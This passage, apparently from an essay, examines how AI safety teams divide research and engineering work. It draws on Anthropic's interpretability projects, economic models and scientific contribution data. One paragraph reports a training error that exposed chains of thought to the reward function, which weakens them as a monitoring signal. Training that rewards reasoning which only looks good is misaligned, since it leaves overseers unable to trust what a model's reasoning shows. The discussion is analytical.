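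OpenAI is the hardest large company to classify. Its research engineer advertisement listed scientific work as well as systems building, which suggests that its engineers are embedded and partly hybrids. But the advertisement, which Piskala consulted in July 2025, was for research engineers in general, and OpenAI's safety teams may divide the work differently.

### Why size matters

A platform team is worth having only if enough people use its tools. Suppose one engineer works full time on shared tools and saves each colleague a tenth of their working hours. On a team of five, the four colleagues together save 0.4 of a person's work, which is less than the one person's work spent on the tools. The team breaks even at 11 people, and at 31 the engineer saves three people's work. The tenth is an invented figure, and some experiments would be impossible without good tools, so a small team might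 sometimes be right to build them anyway. Still, a group of five would find it very hard to justify keeping two people on a platform.

Safety teams seem to start specialising at around ten people, though there are only a couple of examples. Apollo's evaluations team had eight named members in May 2025, including two full-time software engineers, and was looking for a third. FAR.AI had an engineering pod and three research pods when it had about 15 technical staff. FAR.AI's *Head of Engineering (Research)* describes plans to reach 30 technical staff and five research pods within 12 to 18 months. FAR.AI wanted someone to spend 90% of their time building and managing the team, a job that a group of five wouldn't need.

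Small organisations can avoid some of this work by using tools that a larger one maintains. The AI Security Institute spent two years building its testing systems. Apollo tried Inspect, the Institute's testing framework, for three months and then gave up its own, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. A team of five can do the same, but it still needs someone who can adapt the software to experiments its makers did not foresee. With so few people, that will usually be one of the researchers.

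## Who did what in one large interpretability project?

A contribution statement is better evidence than a job advertisement of how people shared the work on a real project. Anthropic published an unusually detailed one in May 2024, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The project was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It broke the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, into parts. The paper has 26 authors, and its statement lists who built each tool, ran each analysis and drew the diagrams.

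### The science

A language model's activations form a long list of numbers for each token. Each number is usually involved in many unrelated concepts, so examining the numbers one by one explains very little. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a model has to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so it gives each concept its own direction, a pattern spread across many numbers. Researchers call these directions features.

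Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had already extracted features from a toy model with one layer and 512 neurons. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is and sets any negative value to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original list:

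x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction and b is a constant. In the 2024 version, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that discourages using many features at once. The penalty multiplies each feature's activity by ‖dᵢ‖, the length (norm) of its direction. λ sets the penalty's weight, and the team used a value of 5.

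Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The team found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, deception and insincere praise. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages. The team could also change the model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature's value. When they lowered one that seemed to represent an AI assistant, Claude answered questions more like a human.

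The larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features, meaning features that never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million working features out of 34 million. The team thought it was probably still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with this method would take more computing power than training Claude had.

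In a job advertisement from around the time of the project, Anthropic told research engineers that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". The project partly supports this, since much the same mathematics worked on a far larger model. But the open problems the paper lists are mostly scientific. In particular, nobody has a correct answer to check the features against, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the features mean anything.

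### What the engineering made possible

Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but if each list of activations had 4,096 numbers (an invented figure), the largest autoencoder would have about 275 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. According to *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, Strad's summary of a recorded discussion among the researchers, the team's earlier autoencoders had fitted on one chip. Adly Templeton wrote the code that split the new ones across several chips.

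*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how this kind of splitting works in the team's later software. Each chip stores some of the features and receives the same activations as the others. It computes what its own features add to the reconstruction, the chips sum these contributions over the network, and each chip uses the total to update its features. Without something like this, the team could not have trained the 34-million-feature dictionary and would have had much less evidence for one of its main findings, that rarer concepts get their own features only in larger dictionaries.

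In the same invented example, storing the activations for 10 billion tokens at two bytes per number would take about 80 terabytes. Templeton and Tom Conerly scaled up the software that collects this data, and Jonathan Marcus, with Conerly's help, wrote a program to shuffle it.

Shuffling matters because an autoencoder trains on a few thousand activations at a time. In their original order, these might all come from one long document about tax law, and training would skew the autoencoder towards tax law and then towards the next document's subject. When Ameisen and colleagues later trained a related kind of network, they found that leaving out the shuffle made the network significantly worse, although they suspect that a partial shuffle would be enough. Without shuffling, the 2024 team would probably still have had a dictionary, but a poor one, and could easily have blamed the method for that.

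A standard way to shuffle a dataset too big for one machine is to split it at random into smaller parts and then shuffle each part. Anthropic described its difficulties with this in an article, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of that article, the team's first method was too slow for 100 terabytes, and it switched to one that makes several passes over the data. Strad puts the amount in petabytes, so the figure is uncertain. In Strad's account, the team kept using a slow shuffle until it delayed experiments enough to justify a redesign. The researchers regularly had to judge whether code was worth writing well or would be thrown away after one experiment, which requires some idea of where the research is going.

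For each dictionary, the team had to run a chain of jobs that collected the activations, shuffled them, trained the autoencoder and analysed the result. It also had to train many small dictionaries before the large one. The computing needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so the team tried many combinations of the two, found which worked best for each amount of computing, and extended that trend to choose the settings for the largest run. A shared program called an orchestrator managed the jobs. Tom Henighan, who led the project, wrote the prototype, Marcus built the core of the final version, and Marcus and Brian Chen made a web page that showed each job's progress. Unlike splitting the autoencoder, the orchestrator wasn't essential to the result, because people could have started the jobs by hand. But that would have been slow,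 and a few mislabelled runs could have distorted the trend and led the team to waste its largest run.

Training finds features but doesn't show what they mean. To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages of text that activate it most strongly, and the paper's examples draw on the top 20 for each feature. Templeton, Marcus and Conerly extended the software that prepares displays of these passages so that it could handle millions of features, while Chen and Adam Pearce built the pages for viewing them. Without the displays, the team would have known that the loss was low but not whether the features meant anything. Even with them, a person who spent one minute on each of the 34 million features would need about 280 working years. The team therefore also built search tools, including one by Marcus, Chen, Jack Lindsey and Hoagy Cunningham that shows which features a given prompt activates.

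Conerly persuaded the team to keep retraining a standard set of autoencoders, called baselines, with the latest code. These served as a control group. The team was generally willing to adopt a change if it consistently cut the loss by at least 1%, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). With several people editing the same code, a bug could easily raise the loss by that much without anyone noticing. Someone testing a good idea against last month's results would then see no improvement and might drop it. A useless idea could look good if a colleague had fixed a bug in the meantime.

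Andy Jones, whose 2021 essay had appealed for more engineers in AI safety, extended the software so that researchers could record activations and put altered ones back into the model. This let the team test whether a feature affected the model's behaviour or was merely active at the same time. In two example prompts, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much removing it changed the output was only 0.12. The team also used attribution, a faster way to estimate a feature's effect, which relies on code by Emmanuel Ameisen. Its correlation with the effect of removal was about 0.81. These are only two prompts, but a team that ranked features by activity alone would probably have explained the model's behaviour wrongly in both.

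The autoencoders were trained only on text, yet many of their features also responded to pictures of the same thing. This was one of the paper's most striking results, and finding it depended on a fairly small piece of programming by Trenton Bricken, with help from Edward Rees, that let the software accept images.

### Who did which part

The contribution statement has one part for "infrastructure, tooling, and core algorithmic work" and another for the paper's results. The table groups the authors by which of these parts they appear in. It leaves out credits for writing, drawing diagrams and leading the project, which the statement lists separately.

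| Credited for | Authors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and algorithms only (5) | Conerly, Henighan, Jones, Marcus, Rees | Marcus built the orchestrator and the shuffle |
| Results only (11) | Batson, Citro, Durmus, Freeman, Hume, Jermyn, MacDiarmid, Mosconi, Olah, Sumers, Tamkin | Citro led the study of a feature for errors in code |
| Both (9) | Ameisen, Bricken, Chen, Cunningham, Lindsey, McDougall, Pearce, Templeton, Turner | Lindsey built the tool for changing features and led the experiments with it |
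| Neither (1) | Carter | Managed the interpretability team and worked on diagrams |

Most of the people credited only for results probably came from outside the interpretability team. Templeton and colleagues say the team had 18 people. Eight of the paper's 26 authors are credited only for finding particular kinds of features or for helping with images, and the other 18 are all authors on the team's 2025 paper too. If those 18 were the team, nine of them worked on both infrastructure and results, four only on infrastructure and four only on results.

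Some of these classifications are generous. Nick Turner and Callum McDougall appear under infrastructure only because they joined a team-wide clean-up of the code, and Templeton's one credit for results is for supporting someone else's analysis. Craig Citro, however, helped to scale up a tool for tracing the effects of features, work that the statement lists under results. Moving the first three out of the middle group and Citro into it reduces the group from nine people to seven, which is still a lot for a team whose employer was advertising separately for research scientists and research engineers.

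The infrastructure heading also covers a good deal of scientific work. Conerly, who isn't credited for results in the table, ran many of the experiments that improved the training method, worked on the study of how loss changes with size, and helped write that section of the paper. The statement doesn't give job titles, so it doesn't show whether the people hired as scientists did this work. It also doesn't include how long each task took, so one line could stand for an afternoon or several months of work.

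Templeton and Conerly, who have the most credits for infrastructure, are listed first on the paper, much as Brown and Mann were on the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic's web version marks both Templeton and Conerly as core contributors.

In the previous section's terms, this was a team of hybrids that included a small platform group and relied on a much larger platform outside the team. The acknowledgements thank Anthropic's Systems team for supporting the computing cluster and two other teams for training Claude 3 Sonnet, without naming their members. The 18 people could concentrate on interpretability partly because others in the company kept the machines running.

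### The change to the sparsity penalty

One improvement is particularly hard to classify as either engineering or science. In the 2023 version, the penalty was the sum of the features' activities, regardless of the lengths of their directions. With no other constraint, the autoencoder could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction. For example, it could reduce a feature's activity from 10 to 1 and stretch its direction from length 1 to length 10, which would cut the feature's penalty from 10 to 1. Bricken and colleagues had prevented this by forcing every direction to have a length of one.

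Trenton Bricken then proposed multiplying each activity in the penalty by the length of its direction and letting the lengths vary. The stretched feature now adds 1 × 10 to the penalty, the same as before it was stretched, so the autoencoder can't lower the penalty by stretching it.

The best possible solution is the same under both versions. If you shrink the directions of an autoencoder trained the new way back to length one and scale up its activities to match, the reconstruction and the penalty stay the same. Anthropic does this after training to keep its analysis code simple. Any benefit of the new version therefore has to come from how easily training finds a good solution, which only experiments could settle.

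Bricken first tried the idea on a related problem. Conerly and Templeton then confirmed that it worked for this one. The team usually compared losses across dictionaries of different sizes, several values of λ and more than one model, which would have been very laborious without the orchestrator and the baselines.

Anthropic's April 2024 update calls this probably the most important change since the 2023 paper. Large dictionaries trained with the old set-up often had a higher loss, many dead features or many near-copies of the same feature. The new set-up let the team train dictionaries with several million features on smaller models without these problems, but dead features returned in large numbers on Claude 3 Sonnet. The team didn't test every change separately, so how much the penalty contributed is partly a matter of judgement.

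A scientist without access to large training runs could have proposed the new penalty but couldn't have shown that it mattered, and an engineer whose only job was to speed up training might never have questioned the formula. Bricken, Conerly and Templeton all worked on the same code, so they could share the idea without a formal hand-off.

The team could not always judge a change by measurements alone, though. They also tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off as a feature's activity grows. It improved the measures they were tracking, but the features became harder to interpret and nobody knew why. An engineer working only to reduce the loss would have kept the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues did use a tanh penalty in 2025, after changing another part of the network, and found that the combination worked slightly better than the alternatives.

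### The 2025 circuit-tracing project

A list of features shows which concepts are active in a model but not how the model gets from one to another. For *Circuit Tracing*, the team trained a more complicated network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for part of the model at every layer. Researchers can then draw a graph of how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all its layers.

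The choice of method again depended on engineering. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute to every later layer, which makes the graphs simpler. Each chip does the same amount of arithmetic as for a simpler transcoder that treats each layer separately, but it sends more data over the network, by a factor equal to the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues say this isn't obvious and advise anyone training one to spend more time on the network code. They also estimate that training one for Google's open Gemma 2 models would take about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip for the version with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for the version with 9 billion. Anyone deciding whether simpler graphs are worth the extra trouble needs to understand both the science and the computing required.

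Unlike the 2024 contribution statement, this one has separate headings for "Development of methodology", "Infrastructure and Tooling", and the interactive interface for exploring the graphs. The interface's own heading marks it as a main product of the research. Separating methodology from infrastructure would make it easier to distinguish the people who invented a training method from those who kept it running.

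The most prominent contributors changed too. The paper marks eight of its 27 authors as core contributors. Five of them (Ameisen, Lindsey, Pearce, Turner and Chen) had worked on both infrastructure and results in 2024, two had worked on results alone, and one, Wes Gurnee, was new. Templeton and Conerly are further down the list and are not marked as core contributors. Both had continued to work on training methods, and they helped write a January 2025 post on the subject in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). One plausible explanation is that, once the team had software for training large dictionaries, more of the new work was building tools on top of it and using them.

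A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post about the 2025 work, complained that the work had few new ideas and was "mostly just a triumph of engineering schlep, massive compute and painstaking manual analysis". The complaint seems unfair to the method, which required several design decisions, but right about how much of the effort went into engineering and manual analysis. Manual analysis is scientific work, even when it is tedious, so the description fits a team whose members do both engineering and science better than a team of engineers.

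The team has since moved from building these tools towards cataloguing what it finds with them. In *Interpretability*, an August 2026 talk, Batson said that trained networks, like living things, are full of quirks left over from how they developed. The team has found many such quirks and traced some to particular directions inside a model. It still has no strong theory of why they arise, and more infrastructure probably won't provide one.

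Other groups have divided similar work more sharply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a family of language models designed from the start to be easier to interpret. According to its credit statement, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail led the design of the architecture and the training recipe. Andreas Madsen built the data loader and the system for training across many machines, which Julius Adebayo used to write the software that trained the models. Madsen also led engineering for the platform that serves the models to users. This arrangement is closer to one in which a platform engineer supplies a research team, perhaps because the project had to deliver a working product as well as a paper.

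### A project by one person

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) is at the other extreme. The paper aims to automate some of the work of interpreting the graphs that circuit tracing produces. According to its one-sentence contribution statement, Giuseppe Birardi came up with the idea, ran the experiments, analysed the data, made the demonstrations and wrote the first draft.

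A table like the one for the 2024 project would list only Birardi, who had nobody to hand code to and no shared code base to protect from colleagues' mistakes. An orchestrator or a team-wide clean-up would therefore have been pointless. The disadvantage is that the statement lists nobody else as having checked the result, whereas Conerly and Templeton checked Bricken's penalty.

Working alone on this subject had also become much easier, because a researcher could study these graphs without first building everything needed to produce them. Six months earlier, a group from Anthropic's fellowship programme, working with Decode Research, had released software that draws the graphs for popular open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), people could also explore the graphs on a public website.

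This doesn't help with every experiment. In 2024, Casper criticised the Claude 3 Sonnet project in a post, *EIS XIII*, and one commenter replied that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests themselves, but "they can't run the scaling experiment". Training large autoencoders has since become easier. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire reports training one with 1,048,576 features, the same number as Anthropic's smallest dictionary in 2024, on a single chip by storing most of the numbers less precisely. But the models under study were small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters. To apply similar techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, the interpretability company Goodfire had to build new infrastructure, which it describes in *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*. This infrastructure let the company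 collect 3 billion activations overnight.

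## When does it pay to split the roles, and when to combine them in one person?

About half of Anthropic's interpretability team worked on both infrastructure and results in 2024, and the rest did one or the other. Economists judge when a mixture like this makes sense by weighing the skill people gain from specialising against the time and knowledge lost in hand-offs between them.

### Coordination costs

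Adam Smith, who made the division of labour famous with his description of a pin factory, thought its main limit was the size of the market. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often what stops people from specialising further. In their model, a team of n people divides a job into equal shares, so each person covers a narrower range of tasks as the team grows. Output per person is:

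y = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is the benefit of specialising, which rises with n because each person can spend more time learning fewer skills. C is the loss per person from coordination, which also rises with n because larger teams have more misunderstandings, delays and conflicts of interest. H is the general knowledge available. The team should keep dividing the work as long as another split adds more to B than to C.

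One of their examples fits research well. Most paediatricians don't specialise in a single childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, and would have to see several specialists to find out. A researcher looking at a strange result has a similar problem, because the result could be a bug, a badly worded question or a discovery. Someone who can recognise all three will probably find the answer faster than three people who can each recognise one.

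Haeussler and Sauermann (2016), in *The Division of Labor in Teams*, add that how much coordination a split requires depends on how the tasks are connected. People who can work separately and pool their results at the end need little coordination. If one person's output is another's input, they need to coordinate at the handoff, and if the work keeps going back and forth, they need to coordinate constantly. Knowledge that is hard to write down also takes more effort to pass on. For example, a scientist's feeling that one batch of replies looks odd is much harder to convey than a file format.

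### A worked comparison

As an invented example, suppose a scientist and an engineer together need 5 days of work for one cycle of an experiment, from design to results, plus 2 days for the hand-off. A hybrid has no hand-off but works more slowly, and takes 6 days. The table compares a project of 12 such cycles with a project of 3 longer ones, in which the specialists need 20 days of work per cycle and the hybrid needs 24.

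| Project | Specialists | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 12 short cycles | 12 × (5 + 2) = 84 days | 12 × 6 = 72 days |
| 3 long cycles | 3 × (20 + 2) = 66 days | 3 × 24 = 72 days |

Both projects need 60 days of work from specialists, or 72 days from a hybrid who fills both roles. The first project has 12 hand-offs between specialists, which add 24 days and bring their total to 84, so the hybrid finishes sooner. The second has only 3 hand-offs, which add 6 days, so the specialists finish sooner, in 66 days.

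The hybrid in this example is 20% slower, which adds more than 2 days to any cycle with over 10 days of work. Splitting the work saves time in those cycles because the hand-off takes only 2 days. If the hand-off took half a day, the threshold would fall to 2.5 days, and the specialists would finish even the 12-cycle project first, in 66 days. A team with slow hand-offs can therefore hire hybrids, or keep its specialists and shorten the hand-offs, for example by having an engineer work inside the project from the start.

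Exploratory work tends to have many short cycles, because each result changes what the team wants to do next. The mirror-image study's five rounds of checking would have meant ten days of hand-offs at the rate assumed here. In a long build with a stable purpose, people can agree on most things once, at the beginning. The code that split Anthropic's autoencoders across several chips, for example, had a fairly stable purpose. But teams don't always know which kind of project they have, and a long build turns into a series of short cycles if the scientists keep changing their minds about what they want.

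The comparison also measures only how long one project takes, and a laboratory may care more about its total output. If both specialists spend the hand-off days on other projects, the 12-cycle project uses only 60 days of their labour, compared with 72 days of the hybrid's. If they spend those days explaining their work to each other, it uses 108.

Colson (2019), in *Beware the data science pin factory*, argues from experience of running data science teams that most of the delay is waiting. Meetings and reviews take hours, whereas waiting for the right specialist can take days, weeks or months, partly because specialists are kept busy. Colson compares two ways of organising three people who look after three products. As specialists, each spends a third of their time on each product, so every change has to fit into three people's schedules. As generalists, each does everything for one product.

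Colson also complains that specialists look for improvements only within their own job. A scientist whose job is choosing algorithms will keep trying new ones, even when adding a new source of data would help far more. That seems plausible for safety research too, but Colson's products were ones like recommendation systems, and the article gives no measurements.

### Errors at the boundary

The worked comparison assumes both arrangements get the right answer. But dividing the work can introduce errors when neither person knows enough about the other's part to notice a problem.

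The mirror-image study again serves as a hypothetical example. The two questions in each pair differ only in the order of a few words. An engineer who didn't know the hypothesis might run a routine filter for near-duplicates, which would delete one question from every pair and so remove the effect. The team would notice that quickly, but a cache would be harder to spot. An engineer could save a lot of money by storing a model's first reply to each question and reusing it in place of the other nine replies. Every score would then be either 0% or 100%, so a model that merely wavered could appear to contradict itself completely, and a scientist who didn't know about the cache might well publish that result.

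Researchers have documented a problem of this kind in reinforcement learning for language models, where a model writes many replies and training shifts it towards those that score well. In the simplest version, the model is supposed to learn from its own replies. But generating replies is slow, so teams usually do it with a fast program such as vLLM and update the model with different software. According to *QaRL* (2026), these two programs can load identical parameters and still give different results for the same question. In effect, the model then learns from replies that a slightly different model wrote. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mismatch to differences in low-level code, numerical precision, and how the programs group their calculations.

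A team that knows about the mismatch can partly correct for it. If the training software gives a word fragment a probability of 0.30 and the fast program gives it 0.25, the team can weight that fragment by 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this adjusts for the choice of each fragment but not for the text before it, which the fast program also wrote. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) treats the mismatch as an infrastructure fault that the usual limit on how far one update may move the model doesn't fix.

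With standard settings, the mismatch can be tiny. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026), which studies a related training method, reports 0.0008 nats per token for unmodified vLLM, where zero would mean exact agreement. The mismatch can grow when engineers store numbers less precisely to speed up generation. This changes the data the model learns from, and therefore the experiment, even though it looks like a pure improvement to an engineer whose goal is speed. None of these papers attributes the problem to divided teams.

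A more worrying case for safety research involves the chain of thought, which is a less useful warning sign if training has rewarded the model for writing reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood criticizes Anthropic's processes, so the case is not evidence that splitting the roles caused the error. But anyone who studied those models assuming training had not affected their reasoning would have been wrong, and could have discovered the mistake only from the code.

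Combining the roles means one person understands both the research and the code, but it can also leave nobody else to check the work. If that person adds a cache and forgets about it, there is no separate engineer who would know it was there. So it is probably safer to have people in combined roles check each other's work than to have one work alone.

### Evidence from scientific teams

Nobody seems to have compared split and hybrid teams in AI safety directly, so the nearest evidence comes from other sciences, mostly from contribution statements. In *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production*, Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues studied 87,002 PLOS journal papers, about 88% of them in biomedical research or clinical medicine. They found a clear division between technical and conceptual work. Authors who did only one thing had most often performed experiments, while those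 who wrote the paper had usually also designed the study and analysed the data.

Much of this division reflects seniority. Authors who performed experiments had published their first paper an average of 6.8 years earlier, and those who designed them 13.2 years earlier. A biologist may therefore do first one job and then the other over a career. Research engineers at AI laboratories are not necessarily junior and may never intend to become scientists, so the comparison with biology is only partial.

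In *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied who worked with whom in 138,787 PLOS papers. They sorted contributors into specialists, who did all their tasks alone; team-players, who shared every task; and versatiles, who did some of each. The large majority were team-players. Specialists supplied materials or analysis tools more often than chance would predict, and performed experiments less often, which suggests that toolmaking is easier to separate from the rest of a project. Yet versatiles usually designed the software. One explanation is that a finished tool can be handed over, while designing one requires some involvement in the research.

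Haeussler and Sauermann also asked whether dividing the work was associated with better papers. Among 12,995 papers in the journal PLOS ONE, those with more division of labour had more citations, but only because they came from larger teams. Among teams of the same size, papers with more division of labour had fewer citations, and papers with more generalists (people who did over 60% of the listed types of work) had more. This favours hybrids, although accomplished researchers may simply get more involved in projects that already look promising.

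Another of their results complicates the idea that new and uncertain work suits hybrids. Teams in newer fields, such as computational biology, specialised slightly more than teams in established ones, mainly because a smaller share of each team performed the experiments. Haeussler and Sauermann suggest that new methods take a lot of learning, so it makes sense for only a few people to learn them. That fits Becker and Murphy's model, in which people specialise more as knowledge grows. However, working in a new field isn't the same as doing exploratory work, since a team can explore an established field or spend two years building an instrument for a new one.

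Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, come closer to measuring exploration. They used 89,575 contribution statements to calculate the share of each team that took part in leading work, such as conceiving the study, interpreting the results and writing. They then trained a model to estimate this share for 16 million other papers. Flat teams, which shared the leading work widely, were more likely to combine ideas in unusual ways, while hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas. The pattern held when the same person moved between the two kinds of team, so it is harder to explain by talent alone, though Xu and colleagues say the causes remain unclear. The finding fits reasonably well with the worked comparison, which favoured wide involvement for exploration and a sharper division for development. But someone can help to lead a study without writing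 any code, so members of a flat team don't necessarily combine the scientist and engineer roles.

Studies of generalists can also mislead, because many of them look at people who work across subjects rather than across tasks. *The Death of Renaissance Scientist* (2023), which covers 4.1 million papers, found that generalist teams, whose members work across several fields, produced more novel work than specialist teams. That doesn't show whether anyone on the generalist teams both designed and built the experiments.

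Contribution statements are also self-reported. Another group of researchers avoided this problem by inferring who wrote which sections of papers from 1.6 million LaTeX files, the source files many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use to write papers. They found that some authors mainly wrote conceptual sections, such as the introduction and discussion, while others mainly wrote technical ones, such as the methods and experiments. About 87% of the contributions they inferred matched contribution statements, though the correlation with records from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, was a more modest 0.6. The same division therefore appears in fields closer to AI research than medicine is. But the person who wrote the methods section did not necessarily write the code, and an engineer who built the whole experiment might not have written any of the paper.

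Software is the largest gap in this evidence. The older PLOS statements put reagents, materials and analysis tools in a single category, so supplying a tissue sample and writing an analysis program could count as the same contribution. PLOS later adopted CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that includes software, and Li, Zhang and Larivière (2023) describe the use of two different systems as a major limitation of existing studies. Even with the newer list, there is little evidence about software. Assraf and Fire (2025), in *Behind the Byline*, sorted the statements of about 403,000 papers into the CRediT roles and found that software made up only 2% of contributions, while in an AI safety experiment it could easily be half the work.

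The data also leave out most of what a laboratory manager would want to know. They don't record how long anyone waited for a colleague, which projects the team abandoned, or what the platform engineers who weren't authors did. And they measure success by citations or novelty, whereas a safety team mainly needs its results to be correct.

### The supply of hybrids

Even if hybrids are better for exploratory work, they are harder to find than specialists. Suppose one applicant in ten is good enough at research and one in ten is good enough at engineering. If the two abilities were unrelated, only one in a hundred would be good enough at both. The abilities are probably correlated, which would raise that number, but a team that insists on both will still turn away many people who are excellent at one.

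Becker and Murphy make a similar point about people who train in both law and economics. These people remove the need for a lawyer and an economist to coordinate, and have become more common. Fewer people combine economics with medicine, because a medical degree takes a much larger investment. Whether one person can realistically do both research and engineering therefore depends on how much there is to learn in each. A scientist can fairly quickly learn enough programming to send a million prompts to a model. Training a network across hundreds of chips takes much more learning, and somebody who does it only twice a year is unlikely to be good at it.

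A scientist can learn to read code, and an engineer can understand the hypothesis, without mastering both roles. For example, a scientist needs to know much less engineering to ask whether the replies came from a cache than to build the cache. Defenders of hybrids can argue from this that nobody has to master both, but that is a lower standard than one person who does everything.

Colson also concedes that generalists can work alone only because platform engineers have already built systems that handle distributed computing and recover from failures. Colson accepts that teams handling petabytes of data may need specialists, which could well apply to Anthropic's interpretability team.

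Finally, Colson's argument holds only when failed attempts take little time or money, because a generalist learns by making many of them. Most prompting experiments meet that condition, but GPT-3 cost too much to retrain when its data filter turned out to have a bug. Before a run of that size, it would have been well worth giving a specialist two more days to check the filter.

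## Why might engineering skill be the binding constraint on alignment research?

People who are good at both research and engineering are bound to be fairly rare. A stronger claim, common in AI safety since 2021, is that engineering skill on its own is the field's binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage currently limits output, so that adding more of anything else helps little. People use this claim to mean at least three different things:

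- Safety teams find it hard to hire good engineers (the hiring claim).
- One more engineer would add more to a team's output than one more scientist (the marginal claim).
- Progress on alignment itself waits mainly on engineering (the progress claim).

Any of these can be true without the others. A team might struggle to hire engineers because it requires them to live in one expensive city, even though it would gain more from hiring another scientist. Another team might publish twice as many papers after hiring an engineer, without those papers bringing alignment any closer.

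### Jones's argument

Andy Jones's November 2021 essay, the best-known case for hiring engineers, starts from GPT-3. Jones didn't think such a model was necessarily dangerous, but thought it might already have some of the faults that would make later systems dangerous, and that fixing them in GPT-3 might help researchers fix them in those later systems. Safety researchers could therefore run useful experiments, where before they could only predict what might go wrong.

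These experiments needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code per project. Few people in AI safety had learned to work on programs of that size, because until about 18 months earlier they'd had little reason to. Even a prototype now took serious engineering, so a scientist could no longer write a rough version alone and pass it on. Jones concluded that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and reported that several other safety organisations felt the same.

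This is a version of the hiring claim and, less explicitly, of the marginal claim. It isn't the progress claim, since Jones says experiments should never be the whole of the field.

The last step of the argument is the weakest because a lack of engineers limits output only if nothing else runs out first, and Jones doesn't compare engineers with ideas or computing power. Anthropic's founders included several of the people behind GPT-3 and the scaling laws, so in 2021 it probably had more promising ideas than it could build. A university group with one graphics chip could accept every earlier step and still be limited by computing power instead of engineers.

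Jones asked readers whether, given a few weeks, they could add a feature to a major machine learning library such as PyTorch, or fix a serious bug in it. Jones chose this test because it was close to what Anthropic's staff did all day. It requires strong software skills but little knowledge of machine learning. Jones told one developer who knew almost nothing about the field that a few months of full-time study would be enough, for someone comfortable with calculus, linear algebra and probability, that machine learning knowledge would no longer be the main obstacle to getting hired.

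### Were engineers hard to hire?

Jones worked for Anthropic and was openly recruiting for it. That gave Jones a good view of which applicants fell short, but also a reason to make the shortage sound urgent.

Some comments under the essay suggest the shortage is less simple. An employee of Cohere, another AI company, said its safety team was also short of technical people. But a self-taught web programmer who had spent four years looking for a way into the field pointed out that Redwood Research's bootcamp had just drawn 500 applicants, for what turned out to be 30 places. An engineer in Ukraine and a parent who could only work part-time from home wanted to help, but Anthropic required people to work in person. Employers were short of people who met a very high standard and could move to the right city, even though other engineers were willing to do the work.

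Engineers' high pay is consistent with a shortage of engineers but doesn't prove there is one. In 2024, Anthropic advertised for interpretability engineers at $280,000 to $520,000 a year plus equity, but it was competing with technology companies that also pay very well.

By November 2026, at least one writer thought the shortage at the largest laboratories was over. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, says there is no lack of incredibly talented engineers who want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Like Jones, Halberstadt gives no figures. Surveys of employers are better evidence than either writer's claims.

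### A worked pipeline

An invented team shows how the marginal claim can be true and then stop being true. Each month, the team can design 10 experiments, build the software for 4, run 8 and analyse 6. Every experiment has to go through all four stages, so the number the team completes is the smallest of these:

min(10, 4, 8, 6) = 4

Suppose a team can design 10 experiments a month, build 4 and analyse 6. It completes only 4, so a scientist who raises the number of designs to 12 doesn't increase output. If each engineer builds one experiment a month, hiring two more raises output to 6. A third would raise the number built to 7, but output would stay at 6 because the team can't analyse more than that. After the first two hires, the team should look for someone who can interpret results.

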